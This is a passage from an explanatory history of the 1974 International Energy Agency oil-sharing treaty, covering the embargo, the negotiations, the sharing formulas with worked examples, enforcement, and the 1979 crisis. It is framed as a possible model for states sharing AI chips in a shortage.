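# The 1974 emergency oil-sharing system as a model for sharing AI chips in a shortage

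## Why did oil importers create the International Energy Agency?

Sixteen oil-importing states founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, in November 1974. Its founding treaty committed them to hold emergency stocks, to cut consumption together in a serious shortage, and to share the oil that remained. Many governments now depend in a comparable way on AI chips, the processors that supply the computing power, or compute, for training and running large AI models. Could states that rely on other countries for these chips make promises like those of 1974 for a shortage of compute, and would they keep them? Both these states and the oil importers are consumer states, meaning that their economies depend on AI chips or oil that they do not fully produce themselves. A consumer state defects when it breaks or evades a cooperative commitment for its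 own advantage. In the winter of 1973-74 the oil importers had few commitments to break, and most of them acted in their own interest.

### The embargo and the scramble

For much of the 1960s, oil importers had little reason to plan for a shortage. Producers could pump more oil than the world wanted, and the United States had enough spare capacity to cover an interruption elsewhere. Rising consumption then used up this spare capacity. According to Auffant (2022), in *Globalizing Oil, Unleashing Capital*, a history based on government and company archives, western Europe and Japan got 80 to 90 percent of their oil from the Middle East in 1973. The United States, which had restricted imports for years, lifted the restrictions that spring and within six months was importing close to 40 percent of its oil. Meanwhile, the exporters had formed the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries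 (OPEC) in 1960 and had learned through it to act together against the big oil companies.

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Later that month the Arab producers, except Iraq, agreed to cut output by 5 percent a month until Israel withdrew to its pre-1967 borders. When President Nixon asked Congress on 19 October for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel, these producers began to stop all shipments to the United States. They then extended the embargo to the Netherlands and, in late November, to Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia. The IEA's official history of its first twenty years (1994) also lists Denmark as a target, but Auffant does not. By the IEA's figures, Arab production fell by roughly a quarter, from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million. The benchmark oil price rose from $2.59 a barrel to $11.65 on 1 January 1974, about four and a half times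 as much.

The producers also treated their customers differently, which set the importers against one another. France and Britain counted as friends and were to receive their usual deliveries. West Germany and Italy ranked as neutral and bore the general cuts. The Netherlands was to get no Arab oil, and any country that helped it risked punishment too. An importer could therefore improve its own supply by distancing itself from Israel, the United States and the Dutch. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, called on Israel to end its occupation of the territory it had held since 1967. Japan, which had long stayed out of the Arab-Israeli dispute, made similar demands two weeks later. On 28 November an Arab League summit in Algiers rewarded these statements by exempting Japan and every Community member but the Netherlands from December's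 5 percent cut.

The Dutch had also endorsed the Community's statement. Their prime minister, Joop den Uyl, told the American defence secretary that a separate stand "would have been suicide" and that the other members had shown no desire to help. His government had by then banned Sunday driving. Yet declining to help the Dutch did not obviously serve their neighbours, because the embargo also threatened much of the oil bound for those countries. Only a fifth of the oil that reached the Netherlands stayed there, and the rest was sent on through Rotterdam's port and refineries. According to Auffant, West Germany received 40 percent of its Arab oil by that route, and Belgium and Luxembourg received half of theirs.

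The refusal also hurt France later. In January 1974, when France was short of gas, its state oil company hoped to bring home gas from a field it had found in the Netherlands. The Dutch government would grant the concession only if the company sold all the gas to the Dutch national gas company. Auffant interprets this condition as retaliation for France's opposition to sharing oil during the embargo.

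Governments also sought oil deals on their own. Britain had reached one with Iran by the end of January 1974, at well below the market price. Its officials still thought the Shah had been in the stronger bargaining position throughout, and they were reluctant to make another such deal. France was negotiating with several producers and soon afterwards traded nuclear reactors for Iranian oil. Japan had favoured dealing directly with producer governments even before the war. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, complained that countries buying at such prices would use up their foreign currency in two or three years. His colleagues at the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff, argued more generally that a deal could be right for the country signing it and still harm importers as a group.

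The United States was poorly placed to criticize other importers for acting alone. In November 1973 Nixon launched Project Independence, a plan for American self-sufficiency in energy, which other governments took as a sign that the United States meant to look after itself. In 1974 it also reached a bilateral arrangement with Saudi Arabia that Auffant considers the most comprehensive of any. Canada stopped shipments to the American market from its Atlantic coast refineries and taxed oil exports, hoping to protect its own supplies of Arab oil. Kissinger accused the Canadians of behaving like "the Arabs of the North". Their prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, later declared the friendship with the United States non-negotiable, which made Canada something of an exception that winter.

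### The companies share out the loss

In those months, Exxon, Mobil, Shell and a few other private multinationals, which moved most of the oil in world trade, ran the closest thing to a sharing system. They had to enforce the embargo against their own home countries because the Arab governments threatened to expropriate or expel them if they did not. But nobody could stop them from redirecting the oil they handled from producers outside the Arab world. They sent more of it to the embargoed and neutral countries and less to the favoured ones, dividing the available supply roughly in proportion to each country's actual or forecast consumption. This practice was known as "equal misery". By Auffant's account, France and Britain lost about 5 percent of their supplies under it, despite the Arab governments' promises to them.

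According to an essay in the American quarterly VQR, written about three years after the embargo, most consumer governments were satisfied that the oil companies had made a reasonable effort to spread the shortfall worldwide. France was dissatisfied because it had expected its pro-Arab policy to earn it better treatment from the companies as well as from the producers.

It is harder to establish how evenly the loss was spread. Auffant also reports a 30 percent drop in Dutch oil supplies at one point in the autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a 5 percent loss for France and Britain unless the Dutch drop was brief. The companies were working with poor information and had no mandate. The IEA concedes in its history that governments would normally have taken such decisions but were unprepared to. By acting in their place, the companies exposed themselves politically in both producer and consumer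 countries. Still, the episode established that a world shortfall could be divided more or less fairly even while governments were competing, provided that somebody controlled enough oil and could redirect it. It also meant that any official scheme would need the same firms. VQR noted that in the mid-1970s more than 80 percent of OPEC's exports still reached consumers through private channels.

### A plan that nobody invoked

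The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the economic forum of the industrial market democracies, had an official plan for sharing oil in Europe. It had recommended that its European members keep stocks equal to 90 days of consumption, and in November 1972 it adopted rules for dividing oil in an emergency. Ocean-going ships and aircraft would receive their fuel in full. The European members would automatically receive 90 percent of the rest, in proportion to their normal consumption. The OECD's Oil Committee would distribute the remaining 10 percent, by a two-thirds vote, to countries in serious economic difficulty.

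The plan could not begin without a unanimous decision of the OECD Council, in which each of the twenty-four members had one vote. A member could abstain and let the others go ahead, but a single objection would block the plan. Activating it in the autumn of 1973 would have meant that France and Britain helped the Dutch, in full view of the producers, by giving up some of the preference they had just obtained. No government formally proposed it. The plan also provided for an advisory body of fifteen oil companies to help governments estimate the shortage, but it never met because the approval needed to call it was also missing. European stocks stood at about 70 days instead of 90, and governments did not try to coordinate their use.

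Ulf Lantzke, who later ran the IEA, thought the decisive reason for the failure was that governments lacked information. In a 1975 article that the IEA quotes in its history, he wrote that they had also trusted the market to adjust and worried about offending the exporters. The OECD sent its members a questionnaire during the crisis, with little result. If Lantzke was right, majority voting alone would not have rescued the plan, because ministers would have been voting without knowing how large the shortage was or where it was. The plan was also too small, since it covered only Europe. Talks about adding the United States and Canada had started in the summer of 1973, but the war began before they were finished.

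### Kissinger and Jobert in Washington

American officials had considered oil sharing a few months before the war and had seen little advantage in it for their country. Europe and Japan produced almost no oil, so in most emergencies the United States would only be sending oil, not receiving it. It would benefit only if Saudi Arabia joined an embargo or if Arab producers singled out the United States, and intelligence analysts considered both unlikely.

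A week into the war, with an embargo suddenly plausible, staff at the National Security Council argued that an agreement to bear equal hardship would work as insurance for the United States as well as for Europe and Japan. An embargo on the United States alone would hurt Americans most, while a general cut in production would hurt Europeans and Japanese most, and nobody could be sure which was coming. Members of the cabinet doubted that American voters would tolerate shipping oil abroad during a shortage, or that Europeans would suffer for the sake of Americans, and it was too late to set anything up for that winter. But the insurance argument made an oil-sharing treaty attractive to the United States even though it had a great deal of oil.

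Kissinger made the first public proposal in London on 12 December 1973, when he suggested an "Energy Action Group" of Europe, North America and Japan. Ministers from the United States, Canada, Japan, Norway and the nine members of the European Community then met at the Washington Energy Conference from 11 to 13 February 1974. The United States offered to make part of its total petroleum supply, including domestic production, available to the others in an emergency or a prolonged shortage, and to share its advanced energy technology. It asked for a sharing formula, criteria for deciding when a shortage existed, and programmes of stockpiling and standby rationing.

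Kissinger publicly called for cooperation with the producers, but he privately told his staff that the purpose was a consumer group that "improves the bargaining position of the consumers", and that his repeated reassurances about avoiding confrontation were untrue. He hoped to bring the price of oil down. He also wanted a code of conduct to limit bilateral deals, and warned that if other importers insisted on going their own way, the United States would do the same and they would see who won. Auffant finds that the larger ambition was to restore American leadership over allies who had been drifting away since the 1960s.

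France's foreign minister, Michel Jobert, objected that the conference would provoke OPEC and that it excluded both the producers and the developing countries. He also saw it as a way for the United States to regain political and economic control over Europe. Kissinger's private remarks support the first objection. France also had a commercial motive, because it believed its own talks with producers were going well and did not want rules that would restrict it.

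At the meeting, the West German finance minister, Helmut Schmidt, criticised countries that tried to save their own hide. Jobert answered that some hides were sleek and others skinny, and that countries with skinny ones had to worry about tomorrow's food. He claimed that the other Europeans secretly agreed with him, and several of them publicly rebuked him. The conference ran into a third day and ended with France opposed by the other twelve countries.

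The communiqué, which the IEA reprints in the documentary volume of its history, records the split paragraph by paragraph. France rejected the joint action programme, which contained the plan for allocating oil in emergencies, and the coordinating group that was to work out the details. It also declined to join the others in stressing that countries should avoid competitive devaluation. Kissinger got his group of consumers, but Jobert won something too, because the conference adopted no code of conduct for bilateral deals. All countries, including the United States, could still make these deals, the practice Kissinger had complained about most.

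### From Brussels to the treaty

The coordinating group met in Brussels from March to November 1974. The Belgian diplomat Etienne Davignon chaired it for most of that time. Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey joined the twelve willing participants from Washington. Because recommendations and loose arrangements had failed the previous winter, the negotiators wrote a binding treaty. They reasoned that a government was unlikely to impose a heavy sacrifice on its voters unless it was confident that the other members would bear theirs. Because the unanimity requirement had stopped the OECD plan from starting, they left it to the new agency's staff to determine when a shortage had reached the agreed level, and gave the members weighted majority votes.

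They still wanted to place the agency inside the OECD, which had the economists, the statistics and the building. A separate organisation might also have looked like a hostile bloc to the producers. But setting up anything inside the OECD required a decision of its Council, so France could veto the agency under the same unanimity rule that had paralysed the importers in 1973. Nobody could be certain what France would do until shortly before the vote. Some within the OECD also suggested tying the agency more closely to it, for instance by requiring the Council's unanimous approval of the agency's budget, but the future members rejected the main suggestions.

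On 15 November 1974 the Council approved the new agency. France, Finland and Greece abstained, but under the OECD's rules an abstention did not block the others. Three days later sixteen states signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in Paris. They included all eight European Community members other than France: Britain, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Denmark and Ireland. The other signatories were the United States, Canada, Japan and the five countries that had joined the talks in Brussels.

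### Who gave what

The United States offered the most. It was the largest consumer of oil and had become the largest importer, but it was also a large producer and had the best prospect of any signatory of managing alone. Kissinger had said in London that only the United States could find a national solution, and even then "with great difficulty". By signing, it accepted that in some emergencies American oil would go to other countries.

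In return, the United States received insurance against another embargo aimed at it. Its allies also promised to build up stocks and restrain demand, which would soften any future shortage for Americans too, since oil trades on a world market. The United States also gained a permanent organisation of consumers in which it had great influence. The political scientist Keohane studied interviews with officials and records of board meetings for *The international energy agency* (1978), and concluded that the United States was the most influential actor in the agency's major decisions. West Germany and the agency's own staff made up the rest of the core group.

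Smaller importers gained little control under the treaty, but they did gain a right to other members' oil in a shortage. In 1973 the Netherlands had no claim on anybody's oil and had to rely on the discretion of Shell and Exxon. Under the treaty, a member in its position could claim oil from the others even if an embargo struck that member alone, and no single neighbour could veto the claim. Membership carried a diplomatic risk for some smaller importers. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland accepted all of the treaty's obligations but felt obliged to declare on signing that it was compatible with their neutrality.

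Norway attended the Washington conference and the talks in Brussels, but it wanted different terms. It expected to be a net exporter of oil for a long time, and its government did not want to commit that oil in advance. Under a separate agreement of 7 February 1975, Norway contributes to sharing in an emergency only "by decision of the Government". The extra oil is to come from cutting Norwegian consumption and from any idle production capacity. Norway takes part in nearly everything else like a full member. The other members were uneasy about the exception and put on record that nobody could cite it as a precedent. The United States also had oil to give, but it could expect to need help too, while Norway, as a lasting exporter, had much less use for the insurance.

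France stayed outside the IEA for almost eighteen years. New Zealand, Greece, Australia and Portugal joined between 1976 and 1981, and Finland and France followed in 1992. France's accession procedure took more than a year. The IEA attributes the long delay to "political perceptions" of the agency that faded as international relations changed. France had joined the agency's emergency oil plan in January 1991, as war approached in the Persian Gulf, before it became a member.

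## What did members promise, and how would the oil be shared?

The negotiators agreed in advance on formulas for reserves, demand restraint and sharing, so that nobody would have to bargain over shares during a shortage. Davignon, who had chaired the talks, described the principle as "equal sacrifice for everybody" in a 1974 article that the IEA quotes in its history. The emergency rules take up the first four chapters of the treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*. The copy on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legal portal, includes amendments up to February 2022.

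### Emergency reserves

At first, each member had to hold enough oil to sustain its consumption for at least 60 days with no net imports, and members promised to work up to 90 days. The Governing Board, where every member government has a seat, raised the requirement to 70 days in mid-1976 and then in yearly steps to 90 days, where it has stayed since 1 January 1980.

Members measure their reserves in days of net imports, using the daily average of the previous calendar year. A state that produces much of its own oil therefore needs a smaller reserve than an equally large consumer that imports everything, and a net exporter needs none. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, an account of the current rules, lists Canada, Mexico and Norway as exempt for this reason. The requirement also shrinks after a few years of falling imports, which might leave members exposed if imports recover.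 In 1982 the Board asked members to try to hold 90 days of their average imports over the previous three years if that was more than the standard requirement.

Governments can buy and store the oil themselves, give the job to a special agency, or require oil companies to hold a minimum. Ordinary commercial stocks count too. Under the treaty's annex, a member counts oil in refinery tanks, bulk terminals, barges and tankers in port, but not oil in pipelines, filling stations, tankers at sea or military stores. It then subtracts 10 percent for oil that would be unreachable even in the worst emergency. It may also count oil stored abroad if the host government has agreed not to obstruct its removal. The treaty would also let members count idle production capacity and the ability to switch to other fuels, but twenty years later the Board had still not decided how much of either to accept.

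This way of counting produces large totals. In July 1975, when the requirement was 60 days, the countries that belonged to the IEA by 1994 already held stocks equal to 109 days of net imports. But a refinery needs some of the oil in its tanks to keep running, so a government could not have used all of it in a crisis. In its 1981 report *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency*, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly called the system's representation of emergency stocks misleading.

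### Cutting consumption

If the group loses at least 7 percent of its oil supply, the general trigger applies and every member must cut its own consumption by 7 percent. If the loss reaches 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent. Both the loss and the cut are measured against consumption in a base period, which the treaty defines as the most recent four quarters, with a one-quarter delay for collecting data. The base period stays fixed during the emergency, so a member cannot increase its share by using more oil after the shortage begins.

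Governments choose how to restrain demand, but they must have a programme ready at all times. The options include speed limits, driving bans on alternate days, limits on heating, publicity campaigns and fuel rationing. A member that holds more than its required reserve may use the excess instead of restraining demand.

This promise is much harder to check than the one about reserves. Inspectors can measure the oil in a tank, but they cannot easily tell how much a government has reduced consumption. The IEA concedes in its history that this difficulty may "soften considerably" the commitment in practice. Members also disagreed about what counted as a measure, for example whether a government could simply lift price controls and let higher prices reduce demand. According to GAO testimony from 1984, a 1983 test of the sharing system showed that the United States was relying on a sharp increase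 in oil prices to restrain demand. Higher prices reduce consumption, but nobody can know beforehand which price will reduce it by 7 percent.

### How to calculate each member's share

The formulas are in Article 7 of the treaty. A member's *permissible consumption* is its consumption in the base period minus the compulsory 7 or 10 percent. The *group shortfall* is the permissible consumption of all members together minus the oil available to the group, so it measures the gap that remains after everyone has cut back. The formula assigns this gap to the members' reserves, in proportion to the reserve that each has to hold:

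reserve drawdown = group shortfall × (member's required reserve ÷ group's total required reserve)

A member's supply right, the amount of oil to which it is entitled, is then:

supply right = permissible consumption − reserve drawdown

The last step is to compare the supply right with the oil the member has, which is its normal domestic production plus the net imports that still reach it. If the supply right is larger, the member has an allocation right and may claim the difference from the others. If it is smaller, the member has an allocation obligation and must give up the excess.

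Suppose the group consists of three states. A uses 10 million barrels a day, producing 6 million and importing 4 million. B uses 6 million and C uses 4 million, all imported. Exporters then cut deliveries to B by 1.5 million barrels a day and to C by 0.5 million, but don't cut deliveries to A. The group's supply falls by 10 percent, from 20 million to 18 million barrels a day, so each member must cut consumption by 7 percent.

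| Million barrels a day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal net imports | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Oil available after the loss | 10 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 18 |
| Permissible consumption | 9.30 | 5.58 | 3.72 | 18.60 |
| Reserve drawdown | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Supply right | 9.13 | 5.32 | 3.55 | 18.00 |
| Gives up (−) or receives (+) | −0.87 | +0.82 | +0.05 | 0 |

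After the cut, the three states may consume 18.6 million barrels a day but have only 18 million, a shortfall of 0.6 million. Their required reserves are in the ratio 4:6:4, as are their net imports, so B must draw down six fourteenths of the shortfall from its reserves, and A and C four fourteenths each. Subtracting each state's drawdown from its permitted consumption gives its supply right. A has 0.87 million barrels a day more than its supply right and must pass on the excess. B receives 0.82 million of this and C receives 0.05 million.

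If all three now take the calculated amounts from storage, each can consume 93 percent of what it normally uses. Without sharing, B would have lost a quarter of its oil. Incoming oil is divided less equally than consumption. A keeps 91 percent of its normal supply while B and C keep 89 percent, because importers with larger reserves have to draw more oil from them. However, each state uses the same fraction of its required reserve, so all three reserves would last equally long. A also has to send away almost 9 percent of its oil even though the crisis had not reduced its own supply, a sacrifice that Nixon's cabinet doubted American voters would accept.

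A net exporter would contribute too, but less. For example, a member might produce 5 million barrels a day, use 2 million and export 3 million. It needs no reserve, so its drawdown is zero and its supply right is 93 percent of 2 million, or 1.86 million. It would owe the others 0.14 million barrels a day, the amount it saves by cutting consumption.

No clause compels a member to take oil out of storage, although the treaty calls the drawdown an "emergency reserve drawdown obligation". The treaty deducts the drawdown from the member's entitlement whether or not the member uses its reserve, so B gets 5.32 million barrels a day either way. B can make up the rest from storage, or cut consumption by 11 percent instead of 7 and keep its stocks for later. Cutting consumption by more than required does not reduce its claim on the other members. In later crises members came to rely mainly on selling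 stocks into the market, without reallocating oil among themselves.

Members cover the first part of a loss by cutting consumption and the rest by drawing on their reserves. At a loss of exactly 7 percent, the required cuts cover the whole loss, so no reserves enter the calculation. If the three states lost 30 percent of their oil, they would have to cut consumption by 10 percent and would still be short by 4 million barrels a day. Covering that shortfall would use up half of their required reserves in a little over five months. When the calculated drawdowns reach this halfway point, the fixed percentages are no longer enough. The agency's staff report the situation, and governments decide on further measures through the Governing Board, which may include deeper cuts in consumption.

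The negotiators also limited what the group could do to outsiders. Members may go on exporting to other countries, and the programme must not aim to increase the group's share of the world's oil in an emergency. In agreements of 1979 and 1980, the United States promised Israel, which was outside the IEA, that it would sell it oil according to the IEA's allocation formula if Israel could not obtain the oil it needed.

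### When only one member is short

An embargo on a single small state, such as the Netherlands, might leave the group's total supply almost unchanged, so the treaty also contains a selective trigger. It applies when a loss of supply would reduce one member's consumption by more than 7 percent. That member must absorb the first 7 percent itself but may claim the rest of the loss from the others, who divide the burden according to their consumption.

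Suppose exporters embargo only C, which loses 1 million of its 4 million barrels a day. The group has lost 5 percent, too little to activate the general trigger. C absorbs 7 percent of its normal consumption, or 0.28 million barrels a day, and has an allocation right to the remaining 0.72 million. A and B supply this in proportion to their consumption. A uses 10 million barrels a day and B uses 6 million, so A must supply 0.45 million and B 0.27 million. They are free to draw on reserves or cut consumption. If they relied on cuts alone, each would consume 4.5 percent less.

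C gets somewhat better terms under the selective trigger than under the general one, because the formula makes no deduction for its reserve. A large country may also invoke the selective trigger for one major region if that region's oil market is poorly connected to the rest of the country. The country's other regions then count as contributors, which reduces how much oil the other members must supply.

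### Who decides that there is an emergency

The treaty lets the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, start the process, whereas the OECD plan had required a unanimous vote. When a loss of the required size has occurred or "can reasonably be expected", the staff must make a formal finding and estimate the loss for each member. The emergency measures then take effect unless governments vote to stop them. Scott, the agency's legal adviser, called this a "more or less automatic system" that needed no political decision (*Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies*, an article based on a 1980 speech).

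Senior officials from the member governments meet within 48 hours of the finding to check the data, and they report to the Governing Board within another 48 hours. The Board must meet within 48 hours of receiving the report and then has another 48 hours to block or change the measures. If it does neither, members must carry them out within 15 days. These periods add up to 23 days, though the IEA's history gives a maximum of 24. The Board can also set a shorter deadline, and if all members agree, it can activate emergency measures at once. In practice, the officials' committee has never met separately from the Board, and skipping a separate meeting would save a few more days.

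The staff still have to use a good deal of judgement, because they can look up normal consumption but must estimate the disrupted supply from company reports, forecasts and diplomatic information. The agency also narrowed the grounds for a finding in June 1980, when Ulf Lantzke, by then its executive director, wrote to governments that the system was meant for export cuts with political or economic motives, war, hostile acts and major natural disasters. It was not meant for strikes, ordinary operating problems or normal market movements, even if they caused a loss of 7 percent. According to the 1984 GAO testimony, American officials went further and held that members should activate the system only in a sudden and severe crisis, when governments would readily accept their obligations. That view makes willingness to share a condition for starting a system that was supposed to start without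 a test of political will.

A member that thinks the staff are too slow can request a finding. If it gets none within 72 hours, it can bring the matter to the Governing Board, which can itself activate the system by a majority vote. Sweden formally asked the agency to act in 1979, but it did not activate the sharing system.

### Weighted votes

Each member has three general votes, and members divide another 100 votes according to their oil consumption. In the 2022 text on Likumi.lv, the United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes of the thirty countries listed, followed by Japan with 17 and Germany with 10. An ordinary majority needs 60 percent of the combined votes and half of the general votes cast, so it requires support from both large consumers and a reasonable number of states.

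Stopping a finding is harder. For the general trigger, opponents need 60 percent of the combined votes and at least 23 of the 30 states. For the selective trigger, they need 27 states, so the embargoed country needs only three allies to keep the measures in force. According to the IEA's history, the selective trigger needed this extra protection because most members would give up oil in a crisis that had not hurt them. The founders also wanted to make sure that neither the United States nor the European Community could block the general trigger alone.

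The consumption votes are out of date because they are based on oil consumption in 1973. The treaty calls for a yearly review of the voting weights, but the Board had not done one by 1994. In the 2022 text, South Korea still has only one consumption vote, the same as Denmark.

Governments have hardly ever counted these votes. The Board works by consensus, and its chairman normally announces a conclusion once he senses enough support. In one of the few recorded votes, in 1976, Italy opposed part of the agency's emergency manual and the others adopted it anyway. The weights still matter, because a government that knows it would lose a vote has less reason to hold out. It is harder to say whether members would still reach consensus if they had to ship oil abroad, since the Board has never had to vote on a finding.

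### How companies would move the oil

States hold the allocation rights and obligations, but companies own most of the oil and the ships. They also know which cargo can reach which port and which refinery can use it. Governments therefore left the companies to redirect the oil wherever possible. By 1994, about forty companies, covering roughly 70 percent of the international oil supply, had agreed to cooperate.

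In an emergency these companies would send the agency monthly figures on production, imports, exports and stocks. Each report would cover the previous two months and the current month, with forecasts for the next two. Governments would send their own reports, which would also cover companies that did not report directly. The Secretariat would use these figures to calculate every member's rights and obligations, then tell governments and companies the results. It would repeat the calculation each month until the emergency ended. Oil company supply experts would move temporarily to Paris to help match surpluses with shortages. They would remain employees of their firms but answer only to the IEA during this work.

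The agency's emergency manual describes three types of company action:

- In Type 1, companies rearrange their own deliveries without any request, knowing which countries are short.
- In Type 2, the emergency team in Paris asks for voluntary offers. A company may offer a complete transaction, with sender and receiver already agreed, or it may offer to supply or receive oil and let the experts find a partner. The IEA's executive director must approve each deal.
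- In Type 3, governments order companies to deliver the oil.

Officials would turn to Type 3 only after voluntary offers had failed to close the gaps and governments had heard the companies' reasons for refusing. A committee of all members, the Standing Group on Emergency Questions, would then decide that compulsory deliveries were necessary. Its decision would bind the governments concerned, which would have to instruct the companies because the IEA cannot give orders to companies itself. This stage therefore depends on national law. GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* explains that the US president had the authority to require companies to provide oil to other countries.

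Sharing oil this way requires reliable figures. A few wrong entries could mean that a state received oil when it should have given some up, and in 1981 GAO listed data errors among its doubts about the system. Since the large oil companies reported separately to the IEA, its staff could at least have checked a government's figures against theirs.

### Protection from antitrust law

Rival oil companies that jointly decide who delivers to which country look much like a cartel. Under American antitrust law, private parties harmed by a cartel could sue for three times their damages. In 1973-74 the companies had avoided coordinating for fear of such suits, and each had redirected its oil separately. The new system required them to coordinate openly, and they held back from some of the agency's early preparations until governments had dealt with the antitrust risk.

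Congress gave the oil companies a defence against antitrust suits in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. Companies can obtain immunity only by following the procedures in the act, according to OpenJurist's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program*, a copy of the relevant part of the statute. They have to keep records, and American antitrust officials attend their meetings. The companies also wanted a defence against customers who might sue when an emergency delivery broke an existing contract. GAO's 1985 report on American participation noted that US oil companies had said they would not take part voluntarily without these defences.

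Congress granted the protection for only a few years at a time. It was due to expire in June 1985, and late renewals caused at least one short gap. During the Gulf crisis of 1990-91, the agency again worried that the protection would expire, and the renewal came into force just in time. A routine delay in Congress could therefore have left the sharing system without its most important companies during a crisis.

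In Europe, the head of the European Commission's competition department wrote to the agency in 1976 that the planned cooperation was compatible with Community law, subject to conditions. The companies later doubted that a letter would protect them if a member state or a private party sued them. They applied for a formal exemption, which the Commission granted in December 1983 for ten years and extended for another ten in 1994.

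### What the receiving country pays

An allocation right is a right to buy oil. Under Article 10, the price of allocated oil must follow the conditions "prevailing for comparable commercial transactions", but in a shortage there may be no agreement on which transactions are comparable. A buyer with a long-term contract might still be paying last month's price while a cargo on the spot market, where traders sell single shipments for immediate delivery, costs twice as much.

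The Board's first detailed rules favoured buyers. They gave preference to long-term contract prices over spot prices and stated that the emergency should not lead to higher prices or abnormal profits. Companies objected, and many governments came to share their doubts, because a company was unlikely to volunteer oil to one country if it could earn more elsewhere. GAO's *Determination of Oil Price in the International Emergency Sharing System* (1982) found that many governments and companies preferred market pricing but had not agreed on how to apply it. It warned that price disputes could block voluntary deals and force governments to direct the oil themselves.

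In 1983 the Board dropped the references to abnormal profits and contract prices, and declared that the comparison excluded no type of market transaction. Since 1994 the rule has let buyer and seller negotiate the price, within the terms of Article 10. These changes made companies more likely to offer oil but weakened the protection for a poorer member. In the example, B has a right to 0.82 million barrels a day only if it can pay the market price.

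The agency set up a Dispute Settlement Centre in 1980, where buyers and sellers of allocated oil can go to arbitration if both sides agree. The centre can handle disputes over late delivery, freight costs or price, but has no authority over disputes between governments about how much oil a member owes. Members had refused to accept liability for the costs that compulsory deliveries might impose on companies.

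### What happens to a member that cheats

The formulas automatically penalise members that hold too little oil in reserve or fail to cut consumption. The agency calculates a member's supply right as if the member held its full reserve and had cut its consumption by the required amount, so a member that falls short on either gets no extra oil to make up the difference.

If B ignores the 7 percent cut and continues to use 6 million barrels a day, its supply right is still 5.32 million, so it must take 0.68 million a day from its own stocks instead of 0.26 million. A full 90-day reserve for B is 540 million barrels, and if all of it were usable, B could continue this for more than two years. In the 30 percent loss described earlier, the same reserve would last less than eight months, and if B had also broken its promise to hold stocks and had only 30 days' worth, it would run out after about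 eleven weeks. The penalty therefore works best in a severe crisis and against a member that has broken both promises. In a moderate crisis, a government with a full reserve can put off unpopular restrictions for a long time, though this leaves it less protected if the shortage gets worse.

The calculation does not protect against a member that refuses to give up oil. If A keeps its extra 0.87 million barrels a day, the agency can tell A that it has exceeded its supply right, but the other members would depend on A's government to enforce the obligation against its own companies and voters. This is the most serious weakness in the design, because the members with oil to give can also best do without the system for a while.

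There are no formal penalties for members that fail to comply. The negotiators planned none, and the treaty does not use the words "sanction", "penalty" or "enforcement" for this purpose. The Standing Group on Emergency Questions reviews each member's stocks and restraint programmes, and the Board can issue non-binding recommendations. The IEA argues in its history that the system's value gives members an incentive to comply. If several members defected, the others would probably stop sharing too, and all of them would be as exposed as in 1973. That threat is convincing for a state that expects to need help, but weaker for one that expects always to be the supplier. It also does little to stop a government that cares more about the next few weeks than about the next crisis.

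In ordinary times, members have often excused one another from their obligations. From the agency's first meeting, they allowed Austria and Turkey several years to build up the required reserves, and in 1980 ministers agreed to consider letting members in particular difficulty hold less than 90 days of reserves. The IEA regards such waivers as legally proper when all members consent, and lists many of them in its history. The waivers kept states in the agency that might otherwise have stayed out or left, but they also made it harder for governments to tell which promises the others would insist on in a crisis.

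A member can leave the agreement but must give twelve months' written notice, so it could not lawfully avoid an allocation obligation by resigning when a shortage began.

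## Why did members compete for oil in 1979 but hold back in 1980?

Members faced their first shared oil crisis little more than four years after they signed the treaty. The loss of oil after the Iranian revolution never reached the 7 percent needed for the general trigger, so the sharing formulas did not come into force. Governments made a loose promise to restrain demand, buyers bid against one another, and the price doubled within a year. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, members again lost a large amount of supply. This time buyers drew on their stocks, and the crisis was over by January. The treaty and the agency were the same in both crises. The most important difference was probably that the buyers who had competed in 1979 now had full tanks and weak sales.

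### A shortage of 4 percent

Strikes in the Iranian oilfields began in September 1978, and by December the country was exporting almost nothing. According to Gottlieb's study of five oil crises, *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*, Iran had supplied IEA members with more than 3 million barrels a day, over 16 percent of their crude oil. Gottlieb puts the net fall in total production in early 1979 lower, at about 2 million barrels a day, or 4 percent.

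There was hardly any shortage over 1979 as a whole. The US GAO report *The United States Exerts Limited Influence on the International Crude Oil Spot Market* (1980) found that world crude production grew that year while consumption in IEA countries stayed about the same. Yet the contract price of oil rose from less than $15 a barrel in late 1978 to about $30 at the end of 1979.

Much of the additional oil went into storage. In the IEA's figures, members' stocks rose from 113 days of net imports in July 1979 to 138 days a year later. If net imports were about 24 million barrels a day, close to members' targets at the time, the extra 25 days amounted to 600 million barrels, or 1.6 million barrels a day over the year. That is almost as much as the net loss from Iran. The figures show that buyers as a group were making the shortage worse, though they do not show in which months companies stored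 the oil.

### The promise to cut demand

The Governing Board met on 1 and 2 March 1979 and estimated that supply could fall about 2 million barrels a day short of expected demand. Members agreed to reduce their demand on the world market by that amount, about 5 percent of their consumption. They could do so by saving oil, switching to other fuels, producing more at home or letting domestic prices rise.

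The governments said they were expressing their "firm political determination", not accepting a legal obligation. They also set the 5 percent as a target for the group, with no figure for each country, so a government that did little could always argue that the others should have done more. The IEA admits in its history that these two features weakened the decision considerably.

It is hard to tell how far members kept the pledge, because it was measured against expected demand rather than past consumption. If forecasters had expected growth, flat consumption was a partial success. But in October the Board called for a continued or greater effort to reach the target by the end of the year, so members had evidently not yet reached it. Gottlieb judges that most members failed to comply, and points out that American oil demand rose 1.4 percent in the first quarter, to a record 20.3 million barrels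 a day. That quarter ended only four weeks after the pledge, so the figure reveals little about whether the United States complied.

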